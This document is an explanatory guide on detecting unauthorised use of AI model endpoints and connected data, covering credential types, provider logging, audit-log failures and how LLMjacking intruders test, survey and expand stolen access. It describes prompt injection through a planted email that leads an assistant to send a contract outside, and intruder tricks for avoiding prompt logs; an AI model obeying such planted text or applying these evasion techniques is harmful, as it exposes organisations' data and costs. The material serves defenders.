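# Unauthorised access to AI model endpoints and connected data sources: detection and escalation

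## What counts as unauthorised access to a model and its data

Unauthorised access to an AI model means using the model, or reading or changing the data connected to it, without permission from whoever has the right to give it. Most companies that use a large language model do not hold a copy of it. Their software sends text to a network address run by a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, called the model endpoint, and receives the answer from it. A company assistant usually also reads company material through a search index, a database or a link to an outside application, which are its connected data sources. An intruder may want free use of an expensive model, or the documents connected to it, which may be worth more.

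Access can be unauthorised even when the login succeeds. Section 17 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* treats access to a program or data as unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and has no consent from anyone who is. This covers both a thief with a valid key and an employee with a valid login who opens files outside their permission. The American definitions in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* are similar. One covers any user, legitimate or not, who reaches a resource that the user may not use, and another covers any access that violates the stated security policy. Under the second definition, an organisation that never wrote down who may use the assistant and for what will find it hard to show afterwards that somebody broke the rule.

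### One request from end to end

Suppose an employee types a question about parental leave into the company assistant. The employee has already signed in, and the login service has issued an access token, a credential that lets one program act on another system after a login or consent. The web application checks the token and can link the question to the employee.

The application then passes the question to the software that runs the assistant, which vendors tend to call an agent. In Microsoft's *Baseline Azure AI Foundry chat reference architecture*, a 2025 template for such assistants, the application authenticates at this step with its own managed identity. This is a service account that belongs to a program rather than a person, and the cloud platform manages its secrets. The employee's name can therefore be missing from the record as early as the second hop.

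To find the leave policy, the agent queries a search index. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes a preview feature that requires two credentials for this query, the application's own role and the employee's access token. The service compares the employee's identity and group memberships with the permissions stored beside each document and returns only those the employee may read. If the application leaves out the employee's token, the index returns only documents that are open to everyone. Two preview versions from 2025 returned every document to an application with a valid key, with or without a user token, until Microsoft changed this in November 2025. Other data sources may not receive the employee's identity at all, because Microsoft lets builders connect them through a shared managed identity or API key. Microsoft prefers the user's own identity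 where someone may later need to hold individuals to account.

Next the agent sends the question and the retrieved passages to the model. An organisation can put a gateway in between, which is software that holds the provider's keys, forwards requests and can log and limit them. In LiteLLM's gateway, each caller has a "virtual key", a credential that the gateway itself recognises. The gateway checks this key and its budget and rate limits before calling the provider, according to LiteLLM's documentation, *Life of a Request*. In Anthropic's gateway guidance, too, the provider's key stays on the server and developers hold gateway credentials instead. The model endpoint therefore receives the provider's key from the gateway, and the provider cannot tell from its records which employee asked unless the gateway adds a label for the user.

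Before the answer appears on screen, the agent saves the question, the answer and a list of the sources it consulted to a chat database. It does this using its project's managed identity. In a later version of the template, Microsoft says this identity needs nearly full rights over the database, including the right to change and delete data. The database holds the whole conversation history, which is much more valuable to an intruder than one answer about parental leave.

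### Keys, service accounts and tokens

An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a service. It works for anyone who holds it and usually doesn't identify who is running the program. In *Artificial authentication*, Graeber found that the logs for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, recorded no identity for requests made with an API key, but always recorded one for requests made with an access token from Microsoft's login service. Graeber adds that attackers prefer keys because they keep working until someone regenerates them. Such credentials are called long-lived, as opposed to short-lived ones, which expire automatically, typically within minutes or hours.

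Providers have been moving away from anonymous keys. Anthropic's *Authentication* now classifies keys tied only to a workspace as legacy and recommends keys tied to a person or a service account. AWS's *API keys*, which covers Amazon's model service Bedrock, recommends long-term keys only for exploration.

| Credential | How long it works | Identity behind the request |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic personal key | For a period chosen at creation, or with no end date; stops when the person loses access to the organisation | One user |
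| Anthropic service account key | The same choice; stops when someone archives the account | One service account |
| Anthropic workspace key (legacy) | Until it expires or someone disables it, deletes it or archives its workspace, even if its creator has left | None |
| AWS long-term Bedrock key | Until its expiry date, if it has one | The AWS user account attached to the key |
| AWS short-term Bedrock key | At most 12 hours | The person or role that generated it |
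| OpenAI access token from identity federation | Until a stated expiry time, one hour in OpenAI's example | One service account |

With the federation in the last row, a program uses the identity it already has from the cloud platform on which it runs. It sends OpenAI a short-lived token that proves this identity. OpenAI verifies the token, checks it against a rule that an administrator has written, and returns an access token for one service account. The program never stores an OpenAI key, so an attacker cannot steal one from it. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes the same arrangement, in which each program gets its own roles and audit trail instead of sharing a key.

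A short-lived credential limits the damage but can still be misused. AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys* warns that a short-term key inherits the permissions of whoever generated it, which can extend beyond Bedrock, and that creating one leaves no log entry because it happens on the user's own machine. The same post includes a sample log entry for a long-term key with a lifetime of 36,500 days, roughly a century. Anthropic points out that federation still carries the risk of a long-lived credential if a long-lived secret one step earlier in the chain can produce identity tokens.

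### Four ways in

The simplest case is a stolen credential. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' threat research and incident response team, says attackers usually get credentials through password-stealing malware, phishing, badly secured file shares, code repositories and poisoned software packages. In cases it handled, attackers connected exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes, and the charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped them. LLMjacking, or token jacking, is security companies' term for using someone else's access to a language model without permission and at their expense. GitGuardian, which scans for leaked secrets, counted 1,275,105 from AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before, though the count does not measure how many of them attackers used.

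A key can also become dangerous without leaking. For over a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Maps were not secrets, so developers put them in public web pages. Then Google's Gemini models began to accept the same keys. In February 2026, Leon reported in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that a scan of millions of websites had found nearly 3,000 keys that now gave access to Gemini. Anyone who copied one could read the owner's uploaded files and cached data and run up the owner's bill. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue*, Google responded by moving to keys backed by service accounts and planned for Gemini to reject the old type by September 2026.

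A team might start a model on its own server for a test, leave the server reachable from the internet, and never add a login. Anyone who finds the endpoint can then use it without a credential. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list exposed endpoints and weak monitoring among deployment faults. The two together make misuse harder to investigate, because without a credential there is no account to log and an investigator has little beyond network addresses. A key written into a web page's code has nearly the same effect as a missing login, since every visitor can read it. A stranger's use of an open endpoint may still be unauthorised, because the British test depends on consent and a missing login does not obviously amount to permission. An owner who had advertised the address for public use would have a much weaker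 complaint.

Unauthorised access also covers people and programs that go beyond the permission they have, sometimes deliberately. Natanzi and Tang include insiders who can already see logs, prompts and data stores. A system's design can also give users or programs too much access without anyone intending it. Microsoft warns that its management portal runs many actions under the service's identity rather than the employee's, so staff with limited roles may see other people's chat threads. All agents in one project also share a single managed identity, so an agent built for the canteen menu can have the same access as one built for payroll. The search index's permission filter is limited too. Microsoft supports up to 1,000 permission entries for a SharePoint file and says that the index may not enforce entries past that number.

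Entry through a supplier is the hardest of these for the customer to detect. A supplier that runs a gateway or a connector (the link through which an AI application reads or changes data in another system) holds working credentials for its customers' systems, and someone who breaks into the supplier can use them. The customer's logs then show a familiar service account doing things it has permission to do.

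Real incidents mix these routes. If a poisoned package copies keys from a developer's machine, the incident begins with a supplier and ends with a stolen credential. The distinction still matters because the first response depends on the route. Responders revoke a stolen key, close an endpoint that requires no key, or narrow an employee's role that is too broad.

### Where prompt injection fits

Prompt injection gets an AI system to treat an attacker's text as instructions. The attacker can type the text into the system (direct injection) or plant it in an email, web page or document that the system later reads (indirect injection). For example, an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and text planted in one message leads the assistant to look up a contract and send its contents to an outside address. The employee is real, the access token is valid, and the employee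 may well have the right to read that contract, in which case the access log shows a permitted account opening a permitted file.

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who talks a customer chatbot into revealing another user's data. At the network level, this is "just another API call with a 200 response code", where 200 means the request succeeded. The evidence is in the prompts, the answers and what the system fetched in between, most of which ordinary access logs leave out.

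A workable test for whether an injection is unauthorised data access is whether the person who ended up with the data, or brought about the change, was entitled to it, regardless of which account appears in the log. A user who tricks a chatbot into writing a rude poem has broken the terms of use but accessed nothing. The customer who extracts another customer's records has obtained data without permission, whether or not they logged in. In the email example, the employee was entitled to have the assistant read the contract, and the breach came when the contents went to an outsider. If the planted text had made the assistant delete the contract, that would be an unauthorised act even though no data left. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* seems wide enough to support this test. It covers a person who obtains data "by causing a computer to perform any function", which on a plain reading includes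 someone who never logged in and only wrote the email.

The harm a prompt injection can do depends on what the system can access. Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

### What an intruder can do

Unauthorised access usually gets attention because of the bill. Providers charge by the token, a small chunk of text, and Unit 42 notes that many set no limit on how many tokens an account can use and bill at the end of a cycle. The victim may not notice until usage is enormous, and has little chance of recovering the money.

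Disclosure can do more lasting harm. Depending on the credential, an intruder may reach uploaded files, stored conversations or anything that the assistant can search. Graeber examined Azure OpenAI in late 2024 and reports that a single credential let its holder query models, download the files that a company had used for fine-tuning (further training of a model on its own examples), upload poisoned ones, and create or delete model deployments. This tampering may outlast the intrusion, because a model trained on poisoned files remains affected after the key stops working.

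Intruders also send the model requests for illegal or abusive material under the victim's name, so the provider sees the victim as a customer who breaks its rules. Providers restrict some models by region or customer, and a stolen key gives the intruder whatever access the victim was approved for. Unit 42 names regional restrictions as one reason for the trade in stolen access. It also says that rival states can use that trade to train their own models, though it describes no specific case.

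### The stages of the work

Defenders have six jobs. They record activity in logs that will later show who did what, recognise when something in those logs is wrong, and judge how serious it is and who needs to hear about it. They contain the intrusion by cutting off access and stopping its spread, and scope it by establishing which systems, credentials and data the intruder reached, and when. Finally, they notify providers, customers and authorities.

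These jobs overlap. AWS tells customers to act immediately on a compromised short-term key, even though it will expire within 12 hours. It also tells them to deactivate a compromised long-term key immediately, but to delete it only after assessing the event. Containment therefore starts before the team knows the scope. Scoping may then reveal a second stolen key, which the team must also contain, and a legal deadline for notification can arrive before scoping is finished. Recording is the only job the team cannot do later. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a company that did not keep its prompts, answers and search queries cannot establish what happened, when it began or how far it spread.

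## Which access logs to keep, and what each can show

An investigator who suspects misuse of a model first needs to know who sent the requests, from which network address, and with which credential. The investigator also needs to know which model they used, how heavily, what the prompts and answers contained, and whether anyone changed the settings, for instance by creating a key or raising a limit. No platform keeps all of this in one log, and several keep the most useful parts only if the customer turned on logging for them beforehand.

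Modipalli (2026), in *Need help in identifying sudden spike in usage*, describes a jump in Azure OpenAI usage and charges in a team's development and testing environments on 22 January. The team confirmed that its own application was not responsible, replaced the keys, later deleted them, and asked on Microsoft's forum where the calls had come from. A Microsoft moderator replied that the usage totals might show whether the spike consisted of many short requests or a few very large ones, but would not identify a caller. If the diagnostic logs had been off at the time, nobody could reconstruct the history.

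The logs have different names on each platform. On AWS, CloudTrail records actions across an account, including use of Bedrock, and a separate invocation log can hold prompts and answers. Azure has an activity log for administration, resource logs for individual requests, and metrics, which are running totals. Google, which has renamed Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, has Admin Activity and Data Access audit logs. OpenAI's audit log and Anthropic's Activity Feed mainly cover administration. On a self-hosted server, the operator has to set up all the logging, usually with a gateway or a reverse proxy (a web server that receives requests and passes them to the model). In the table, "if on" marks a log the customer has to enable.

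| Platform | Who, and with which credential | From where | Which model, and how much | What content | Which settings changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | CloudTrail (user and key ID) | CloudTrail | CloudTrail for the model; invocation log, if on, for text tokens | Invocation log, if on | CloudTrail |
| Azure OpenAI | Resource log, if on, and only for Entra ID logins | Resource log, if on, with the address partly masked | Resource log, if on, for the model; metrics for text tokens | Gateway log only | Activity log |
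| Google Vertex AI | Data Access log, if on | Data Access log, if on | Data Access log, if on, for the model; a separate metadata log for text tokens | Request-response log, if on | Admin Activity log |
| OpenAI API | Usage totals, by API key; audit log, if on, for administrators | Audit log, if on, for administrators | Usage totals | Stored responses, unless storage is off | Audit log, if on |
| Anthropic API | Activity Feed, if on; coverage of model requests is unclear | The same | Usage reports, as totals | Not in the Activity Feed | Activity Feed, if on |
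| Self-hosted server | Gateway or proxy log, if callers must log in | Gateway or proxy log | Gateway or model server log | Gateway log, if set to keep it | The operator's own change records |

### Amazon Bedrock

CloudTrail records ordinary calls to Amazon Bedrock models by default, though one source disagrees. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* lists InvokeModel, the basic command for sending a prompt to a Bedrock model, as a management event, the class of event that CloudTrail logs by default. It also lists InvokeModel's streaming version and the two newer Converse commands, and prints a sample InvokeModel entry in the category "Management". Prowler's *CloudTrail logs Amazon Bedrock API calls for security auditing*, which documents one check in a tool that inspects cloud accounts, says that management events do not capture InvokeModel. AWS's documentation settles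 the point because AWS runs the service. By default, however, CloudTrail provides only a searchable history of recent events. For a lasting record, the customer has to create a trail, which delivers the log files to a storage bucket.

The sample entry has the user's name, the ID of the access key, the time, the network address, the client software and the model, but no prompt or answer. When an answer is streamed, CloudTrail adds another entry at the end with the number of text tokens. The extra entry has the same event name, user and address as the original call, so counting all entries counts each streamed request twice. AWS advises counting only entries of the type AwsApiCall.

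CloudTrail treats the use of Bedrock's agents and knowledge bases (searchable document collections) as data events. It logs these events only after the customer selects the relevant resource type, and logging them costs extra.

| Activity | CloudTrail events | Resource type to select |
|---|---|---|
| Running an agent | InvokeAgent | AgentAlias |
| Running an agent defined inside the request | InvokeInlineAgent | InlineAgent |
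| Searching a knowledge base | Retrieve, RetrieveAndGenerate | KnowledgeBase |
| Running a flow, a multi-step workflow | InvokeFlow | FlowAlias |
| Filling in a stored prompt | RenderPrompt | Prompt |
| Applying a guardrail, a content filter | ApplyGuardrail | Guardrail |
| Two-way streaming and asynchronous calls | InvokeModelWithBidirectionalStream, StartAsyncInvokes, GetAsyncInvoke | Model, AsyncInvoke |

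AWS publishes a command that it says logs all Bedrock data events, but the command selects only agent aliases, knowledge bases, flows and guardrails. A team that runs it unchanged will have no record of inline agents, stored prompts, or the calls in the last row.

The customer needs the invocation log to see prompts and answers. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, this log is off by default, and turning it on covers only one account in one Region (AWS's term for a group of data centres). An intruder with a broad enough credential could therefore call models in a Region that the company has never used and where the log is still off. CloudTrail would still record the call, since a trail created in the AWS console covers all Regions by default, but it would not record the prompt.

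Bedrock's invocation log includes the caller's identity, the model, the text tokens and up to 100 KB each of the prompt and the answer. Anything larger has to go to Amazon's S3 storage, so a team that sends its log only to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, risks missing the prompts with the most data. The log has no network address, so an investigator has to get it from the matching CloudTrail entry, which the request ID in both logs should make possible to find. The caller supplies the optional tags and Bedrock fills in every other field, so a "production" tag is not evidence that the request came from the production system.

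Most of this does not apply to Bedrock's second network address, bedrock-mantle. The invocation log doesn't cover it, and AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* classes model calls there as data events, which CloudTrail does not log by default. Even when logged, these calls appear under a different source name, so searches and alerts written for ordinary Bedrock calls will miss them. AWS's *Responses API* recommends the ordinary address for new applications unless they need something that only bedrock-mantle offers. A company that follows this advice should still log or block bedrock-mantle, because a thief could use it with a stolen key that works at both addresses.

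### Azure OpenAI, with and without a gateway

Azure generates resource logs automatically, but according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*, the customer has to route them to a log store to save or search them. A customer who never did this has only the metrics, which Microsoft breaks down by model, deployment and region but not by caller.

Even after a customer sets up the routing, the log entries contain fairly little detail. Microsoft's *Implement logging and monitoring for Azure OpenAI models* compares Azure's own logging with what a gateway can add. Azure's own logs omit prompts and answers and mask the last of the four numbers in the caller's IP address, which leaves 256 possible addresses. They record the caller's identity only for logins through Entra ID, Microsoft's login service.

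Graeber published the two entries that a single test request produced in October 2024, one in Azure's resource log and one in the log of a gateway in front of it.

| Field | Azure's entry | The gateway's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the entry | 14:58:19 | 14:51:06 |
| Time of the request | A number that converts to 14:51:06 | No separate field |
| Identity | The gateway's own service account | User 1, with the subscription "TestSubscription" |
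| Network address | 172.171.136, last number masked | 123.112.142.27 |
| Client software | Absent | PowerShell 7.2.5 on a Mac |
| Model | gpt-35-turbo, version 0301 | gpt-35-turbo |
| Amount | 72 bytes in, 339 bytes out | 10 text tokens in, 9 out |
| Content | Absent | The prompt, "Hello!", and the whole answer |
| Result | Code 200 (success) | Code 200 |
| Duration | 326 milliseconds | 356 milliseconds, including 348 for the call to Azure |
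| Correlation ID | Begins 3715f36e | Begins c355b520 |
| Request ID in the response header | Absent | Begins 3715f36e |

Azure's entry shows the gateway's identity and presumably the gateway's address. An investigator with only this entry might conclude that a trusted company service had sent the request. The gateway's entry shows the full address of whoever was using PowerShell and the subscription under which they called the gateway.

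The entry timestamps are also unreliable. Azure's entry is timestamped seven minutes later than the gateway's, and Graeber does not explain the gap. The true time is in another field, counted in ten-millionths of a second since the year 1. On a busy service, an investigator who matched the two logs by their entry timestamps would pair the wrong requests.

Both entries have a CorrelationId field, but the values differ. Azure's value matches apim-request-id, a header in the gateway's response. The gateway logs this header only if configured to. When the header is logged, an investigator can match each entry in one log to exactly one entry in the other.

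The gateway's identity also helps find traffic that bypassed the gateway. If every request is supposed to pass through the gateway, an Azure log entry with a different identity, or none, came from somebody who reached the model endpoint directly.

A gateway log can still be incomplete. According to Graeber, this gateway logs at most 8,192 bytes of a request's text, and a prompt with a few retrieved documents can easily be longer. Microsoft's design copies longer prompts and answers to a separate database, but it does not cover the further configuration that streamed answers need.

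### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google logs administrative changes to Vertex AI, and customers can't turn that log off. It records model requests in the Data Access logs, which are off until the customer enables them, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* explains that what these logs show depends on the credential. If a person or program logs in with its own identity, the log records that identity and the network address. With a standard API key, the log records the address and the service account bound to the key, which is the same no matter who uses the key. Keys for Google's "express mode" leave no audit log that the customer can see.

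Google Cloud can store samples of prompts and answers from Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude in a database table, separate from the Data Access log. The table doesn't record the caller's identity or address, so to connect a suspicious prompt to a caller, an investigator has to match it with the Data Access log, probably by time and model. Requests that the sampling skipped have no entry in the table to match.

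OpenAI's audit log covers logins and changes to keys, users, service accounts, projects and limits. An owner of the organisation has to enable it, and after that it can't be disabled in the settings without contacting OpenAI support, according to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*. The field list in OpenAI's *Audit Logs* shows that an entry can include the key or login session behind a change and, for a session, the network address. The log doesn't include model requests, but the customer has usage totals for those, which OpenAI can group by API key. OpenAI can also store API calls for later review, though a contributor to the forum thread *How do I enable logging for the OpenAI API?* says this is meant for fine-tuning and evaluation more than for auditing.

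Anthropic's Activity Feed covers only activity after the customer enables it, with a narrow exception for customers enrolled in Access Transparency, according to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*. Anthropic's pages leave some doubt about whether the feed logs inference, meaning the use of the model itself. Anthropic's announcement for API customers says it does not, but the feed's documentation describes an entry type for requests that "called the Claude API" with a customer's key. These entries include the key's ID, the network address and the client software. The two statements are compatible if the entry type covers only requests such as file uploads, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it does. A customer can find out by sending a test prompt and checking the feed for an entry, though the feed won't include the prompt's text. Anthropic's *Compliance API* limits access to content to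 Claude Enterprise, the product for companies whose staff use Anthropic's apps.

Some entries in the feed are easy to misread. A "viewed" entry for a chat means that an app loaded the chat, possibly in the background, not that a person read it. Processes that Anthropic runs on a user's behalf can appear under that user's name. Since September 2026 the feed has also omitted file names. An investigator can look up a name by the file's ID only while the file exists, so a team that deletes exposed files before looking up their names may never learn what they were. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* suggests checking whether an entry belongs to the person it names by comparing the user ID with the company's login records and the address with its network logs.

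### A self-hosted server

With a self-hosted model, no provider has a second copy of the logs. The model server's own logs vary with the software and its settings, and are often meant for troubleshooting. A reverse proxy in front of the server normally logs each caller's address, the time, the path and the result. It can identify the caller only if it requires a login, and it doesn't usually record the text of prompts. A gateway that gives each caller a separate key can both identify the caller and record the prompt text.

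When the model server is behind a proxy, every request seems to come from the proxy's address, as with Azure in Graeber's example. The operator should therefore rely on the log from the point where callers first connect. The operator also has to make sure that nobody can reach the model server by another route, since the proxy's log would not include those requests. Anyone who takes over the machine can probably edit the logs on it, so the server should send entries to another machine as soon as it writes them.

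### How OpenAI lost three months of audit events

An audit log can be missing events even when the customer has enabled it. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company split a large internal service into smaller ones in November 2025, and one of the new services lacked the correct value for an environment variable it needed to publish audit events. Customers could still create keys and add users, but events from the affected endpoints did not reach the audit log.

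OpenAI's alerts did not detect the failure because an unrelated fault in the same publishing system had disrupted the monitoring, and the company had no alert for a fall in the number of events. OpenAI did not notice the problem for about three months, until customers reported it. It opened an incident at 16:47 Pacific time on 19 February 2026. Its engineers found records of failed attempts to write to the queue that carries audit events, traced them to the missing setting and deployed a fix at 19:04.

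Recovering the lost events was much harder. The Azure team told OpenAI that it had no detailed history of changes to the database, and OpenAI's data pipelines had not kept every change either. On 22 February, OpenAI began rebuilding what it could from other data. The loss affected 18 types of event, including the creation, change and deletion of API keys, service accounts and projects.

The rebuilt entries have no actor field, because OpenAI had not stored its contents anywhere else. The field would have identified the user, key or service account behind each change. For changes made in a login session, it would also have included the network address, the client software, and JA3 and JA4 fingerprints, which help to recognise the same program when it connects from different addresses. For six types of event, including updates to keys, users and organisation settings, OpenAI could restore only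 the latest change to each item.

If an intruder had used an administrator's stolen login to create an API key that December, the restored log might show that the key was new, but not whose login had created it or from where. If the intruder had instead widened an existing key's permissions and later changed them back, the log would show only the second change, and the key would look unchanged.

OpenAI now measures publishing errors and separately monitors for unexpected drops in any type of event. It is also adding the actor's details to the database records, so that a future recovery would have a second source. It suggested that affected customers check their own identity and change-management logs for the missing period, but this may not help with an intruder, who would have no reason to file a change request. OpenAI's help page describes the audit log as "an immutable record", which may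 well be true of the events that reach it, but immutability does not help recover events that were never logged.

### Whether to store prompts

For some incidents, such as the planted email that leads an assistant to a contract, no other record can replace the text of the prompts and answers. The text matters less when a thief only wants free use of the model, because an unfamiliar address and a jump in usage are usually enough to show the theft. The prompts then mainly show whether the thief was producing illegal material in the company's name.

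Red Canary's *Cloud Service Hijacking* raises two objections to keeping prompts: users may have privacy concerns, and the intruder's requests can be explicit and disturbing for the staff who have to read them. The larger danger may be that the log exposes restricted data. Even an assistant that enforces each employee's permissions copies the passages it retrieves into the prompt, which is then logged. Anyone who can read the log, or who steals it, can therefore see passages retrieved for every employee, including payroll staff, without passing the original permission checks.

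A company still has to decide which logs to keep, because it can't rely on the provider's copy. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. It keeps them to enforce its own policies, so a customer should not count on having them for an investigation. OpenAI's Responses API, one of its interfaces for sending prompts, also stores responses for at least 30 days unless the request or the account turns this off. Customers approved for "Zero Data Retention" can have OpenAI leave their content out of the abuse logs and turn off response storage. This protects their users' privacy, but then only the customer can preserve the evidence.

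Providers may also limit the choice. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic requires business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of retention. OpenAI was testing an alternative with early customers in August. OpenAI's system looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends the company a narrow safety signal without the prompts. The prompts stay on the customer's systems or are encrypted with keys the customer controls.

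The best compromise is probably to keep the details of every request (who, when, from where, which model, how many text tokens) for a long time and the text for a much shorter one. Keeping the text is most useful for assistants that can read sensitive documents or change records, and may be unnecessary for a tool that only rewrites advertising copy. Storing the text apart from the callers' identities, linked by a shared request ID, also helps. A thief who took only the text would then not automatically know who wrote it, although what people write can still identify them.

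### Protecting the logs, and noticing when they stop

Retention differs widely between services. Anthropic keeps its Activity Feed for six years. OpenAI sets no fixed period for the API audit log and keeps it on a "best-effort basis", so it tells customers with retention requirements to export their own copies. OpenAI's separate log service for enterprise customers keeps records for only 30 days. That is too short for investigating a theft discovered after three months, especially as the investigator also needs records of normal use from before the theft. A year is a sensible starting point for all logs except the text of prompts, though this figure is an untested judgement.

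The copies should be kept where the people and programs using the model cannot alter them. Bedrock delivers the invocation log only to storage in the same account and Region, where an intruder with administrator rights could delete it, so the customer has to copy it to a separate account, preferably into storage that blocks deletion until a set date. Google lets customers route logs from a whole organisation to one place, but this can widen access. Reading Data Access logs in their default location requires a special role, but once they are routed to the customer's own storage location, anyone with permission to read that location can read them.

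Google also suggests excluding the Data Access logs if they put a project over its logging allowance. This saves money, but these logs record the caller's identity and address, so a copy should go to cheaper storage first.

Intruders sometimes switch logging off, and that change usually appears in another log. CloudTrail records changes to Bedrock's invocation logging, and OpenAI's audit log records changes to the storage of API calls. In Google Cloud, removing audit logging is recorded as a change of access policy, as the security company Permiso saw in one investigation. These entries need the same protection as the log that was switched off.

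A log can also stop because of a fault, as OpenAI's did, and then there may be no entry to find. A good check for model requests is to compare the log with a count from another source. Azure's request metric needs no configuration, and AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle inference using CloudWatch metrics* describes a count of completed requests for that address. If the metric shows 40,000 requests in a day and the log has 31,000, some requests are not reaching the log.

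This does not work for administrative events, which are too rare. A company may create a service account once every few months, so a log without such events looks normal. An alert on the whole log may not help either, because other events can continue. Logins, for example, are not on OpenAI's list of affected events. A more reliable method is to make a harmless change every week, such as creating and deleting a service account, and check that both events arrive with the actor's details filled in. A scheduled test prompt can do the same for each model endpoint and Region. Any customer who ran the service-account test against an affected endpoint could have found OpenAI's fault within about a week of its start.

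## How stolen credentials are used, and the traces they leave

People who steal access to a language model tend to test the credential, then find out what it can reach, and only then use it heavily. The first two steps cost almost nothing and can come days before the bill, so a defender who recognises them can revoke the credential while the loss is still small.

*"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) follows this sequence through victims' logs. In October 2026, at least nine companies that provide hosting or tools for AI developers disclosed security incidents. The attackers were looking for environment variables, the settings where programs often store keys, and especially for keys to AI models. Wiz, the security company where Read and McCarthy work, then saw strangers using two business customers' keys and traced the theft to one of the breached suppliers.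 One of the two cases includes nearly every step of the sequence.

### The leak and the first test

The theft of a key rarely shows in the owner's model logs, because copying it from a code repository, a laptop or a supplier's server does not involve the model endpoint. The first visible trace is usually a request to test whether the key works.

In the cases Wiz studied, someone at a residential internet address tested the stolen keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft, spending one minute trying keys from several organisations. The caller's request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 failed, but a request to Opus 5.5 then succeeded. Until then, the supplier's servers had used both keys heavily, so a request from a household connection stood out, though little else about it was unusual.

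Over the next few days the keys received only 14 to 120 calls a day, all from the same small program written in Go. The calls on the two keys came about a minute apart, so Wiz concludes that a single job was checking whether they still worked. Each owner had only its own log and couldn't have seen that match, but could have noticed an unfamiliar program calling a few times an hour.

Intruders testing stolen credentials used to be easier to recognise. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described intruders who took cloud credentials from a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. They sent Bedrock requests with the maximum answer length set to -1, which is invalid. Bedrock rejected these with the error ValidationException, whereas a credential without permission would have produced AccessDenied. The intruders could therefore tell that the credential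 worked without the model writing anything. CloudTrail recorded each attempt as an InvokeModel event, with the error code added to the usual details.

Sysdig published a detection rule that looks for InvokeModel calls that fail with a ValidationException. The rule is still worth running, but a developer's malformed request will also trigger it. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours"), reports that thieves now test credentials with the maximum output set to one token, so the request succeeds and costs almost nothing. The standard CloudTrail entry looks like that of any other successful call, so defenders need the invocation log, which records the requested maximum and the output count of one.

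### Surveying models, limits and logging

Four days after the first test in the Wiz case, dozens of rotating proxy addresses sent one call to each of a long list of models, from Amazon, DeepSeek, OpenAI and others. Every call worked except the one to Fable. A few hours later, a script at a residential address looked up the account's limits for Bedrock and for EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. Heavy traffic began from that address 22 seconds later, so the owner had a few hours to respond to the model calls but almost no time to respond to the lookup.

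Other intruders ask about models without calling them. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in which the security company Entro deliberately leaked working AWS keys. One intruder began with GetCostAndUsage, which returns an account's spending, probably to judge how much the key was worth. Another called GetFoundationModelAvailability nine times in a row from what appeared to be a web browser, which is odd for a key made for a program.

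None of the intruders Entro observed called GetCallerIdentity, the usual way to check which AWS identity a credential belongs to. Entro suspects they avoided it because defenders watch for it. A team that alerted only on that call would have missed all of them.

The pace of calls is another clue. In the Wiz case, a second machine mapped limits and models across Regions with more than a thousand calls in under a minute. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an intrusion run by AI software that made 56 calls in 141 milliseconds. The intruder in that case also used eight identities in four accounts over 16 days, so anyone who examined one identity at a time would have seen only part of the activity. Speed alone doesn't prove an intrusion or the involvement of AI, since ordinary scripts are fast too. Rapid calls are stronger evidence when the identity making them normally makes only a handful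 a day.

The intruders Sysdig observed also read the logging settings, with GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration, to find out whether the account owner would be able to read their prompts. OAI Reverse Proxy, the resale software that Sysdig linked to the attack, will not use any AWS key with prompt logging switched on, for "privacy". Most victims of this kind of software will therefore have no record of the prompts, and turning on the invocation log may put off some thieves. This call is weak evidence of an intrusion, because tools that inspect cloud accounts for weaknesses may check the same setting.

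### Making the access bigger and harder to remove

According to Unit 42, an intruder with a developer's or administrator's login can create new keys, set up models, remove spending limits, and disable usage alerts and logging. New keys matter most for the response because they keep working after the owner revokes the stolen key.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents handled by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. It describes a group, tracked by Google as UNC6993, that got in through a misconfigured service account key. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, the group then tried to create more keys and switch on related services, and charges quickly passed $100,000. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, adds that in several incidents the victim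 had never activated the model services the intruders used. A company with no AI project, and so no reason to watch for model use, can still be billed for it. Google advises treating any unauthorised activation as a critical incident.

Another intruder used what Google calls "burn and rotate", creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get round rate limits. The intruder also watched the victim's billing page to see how much the traffic was costing. This activity leaves records of accounts deleted soon after they were created, and of usage by accounts that no longer exist. An investigator who lists only current accounts will miss the deleted ones.

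The table gives the main AWS events for each step, with an innocent explanation to rule out.

| Step | What to look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
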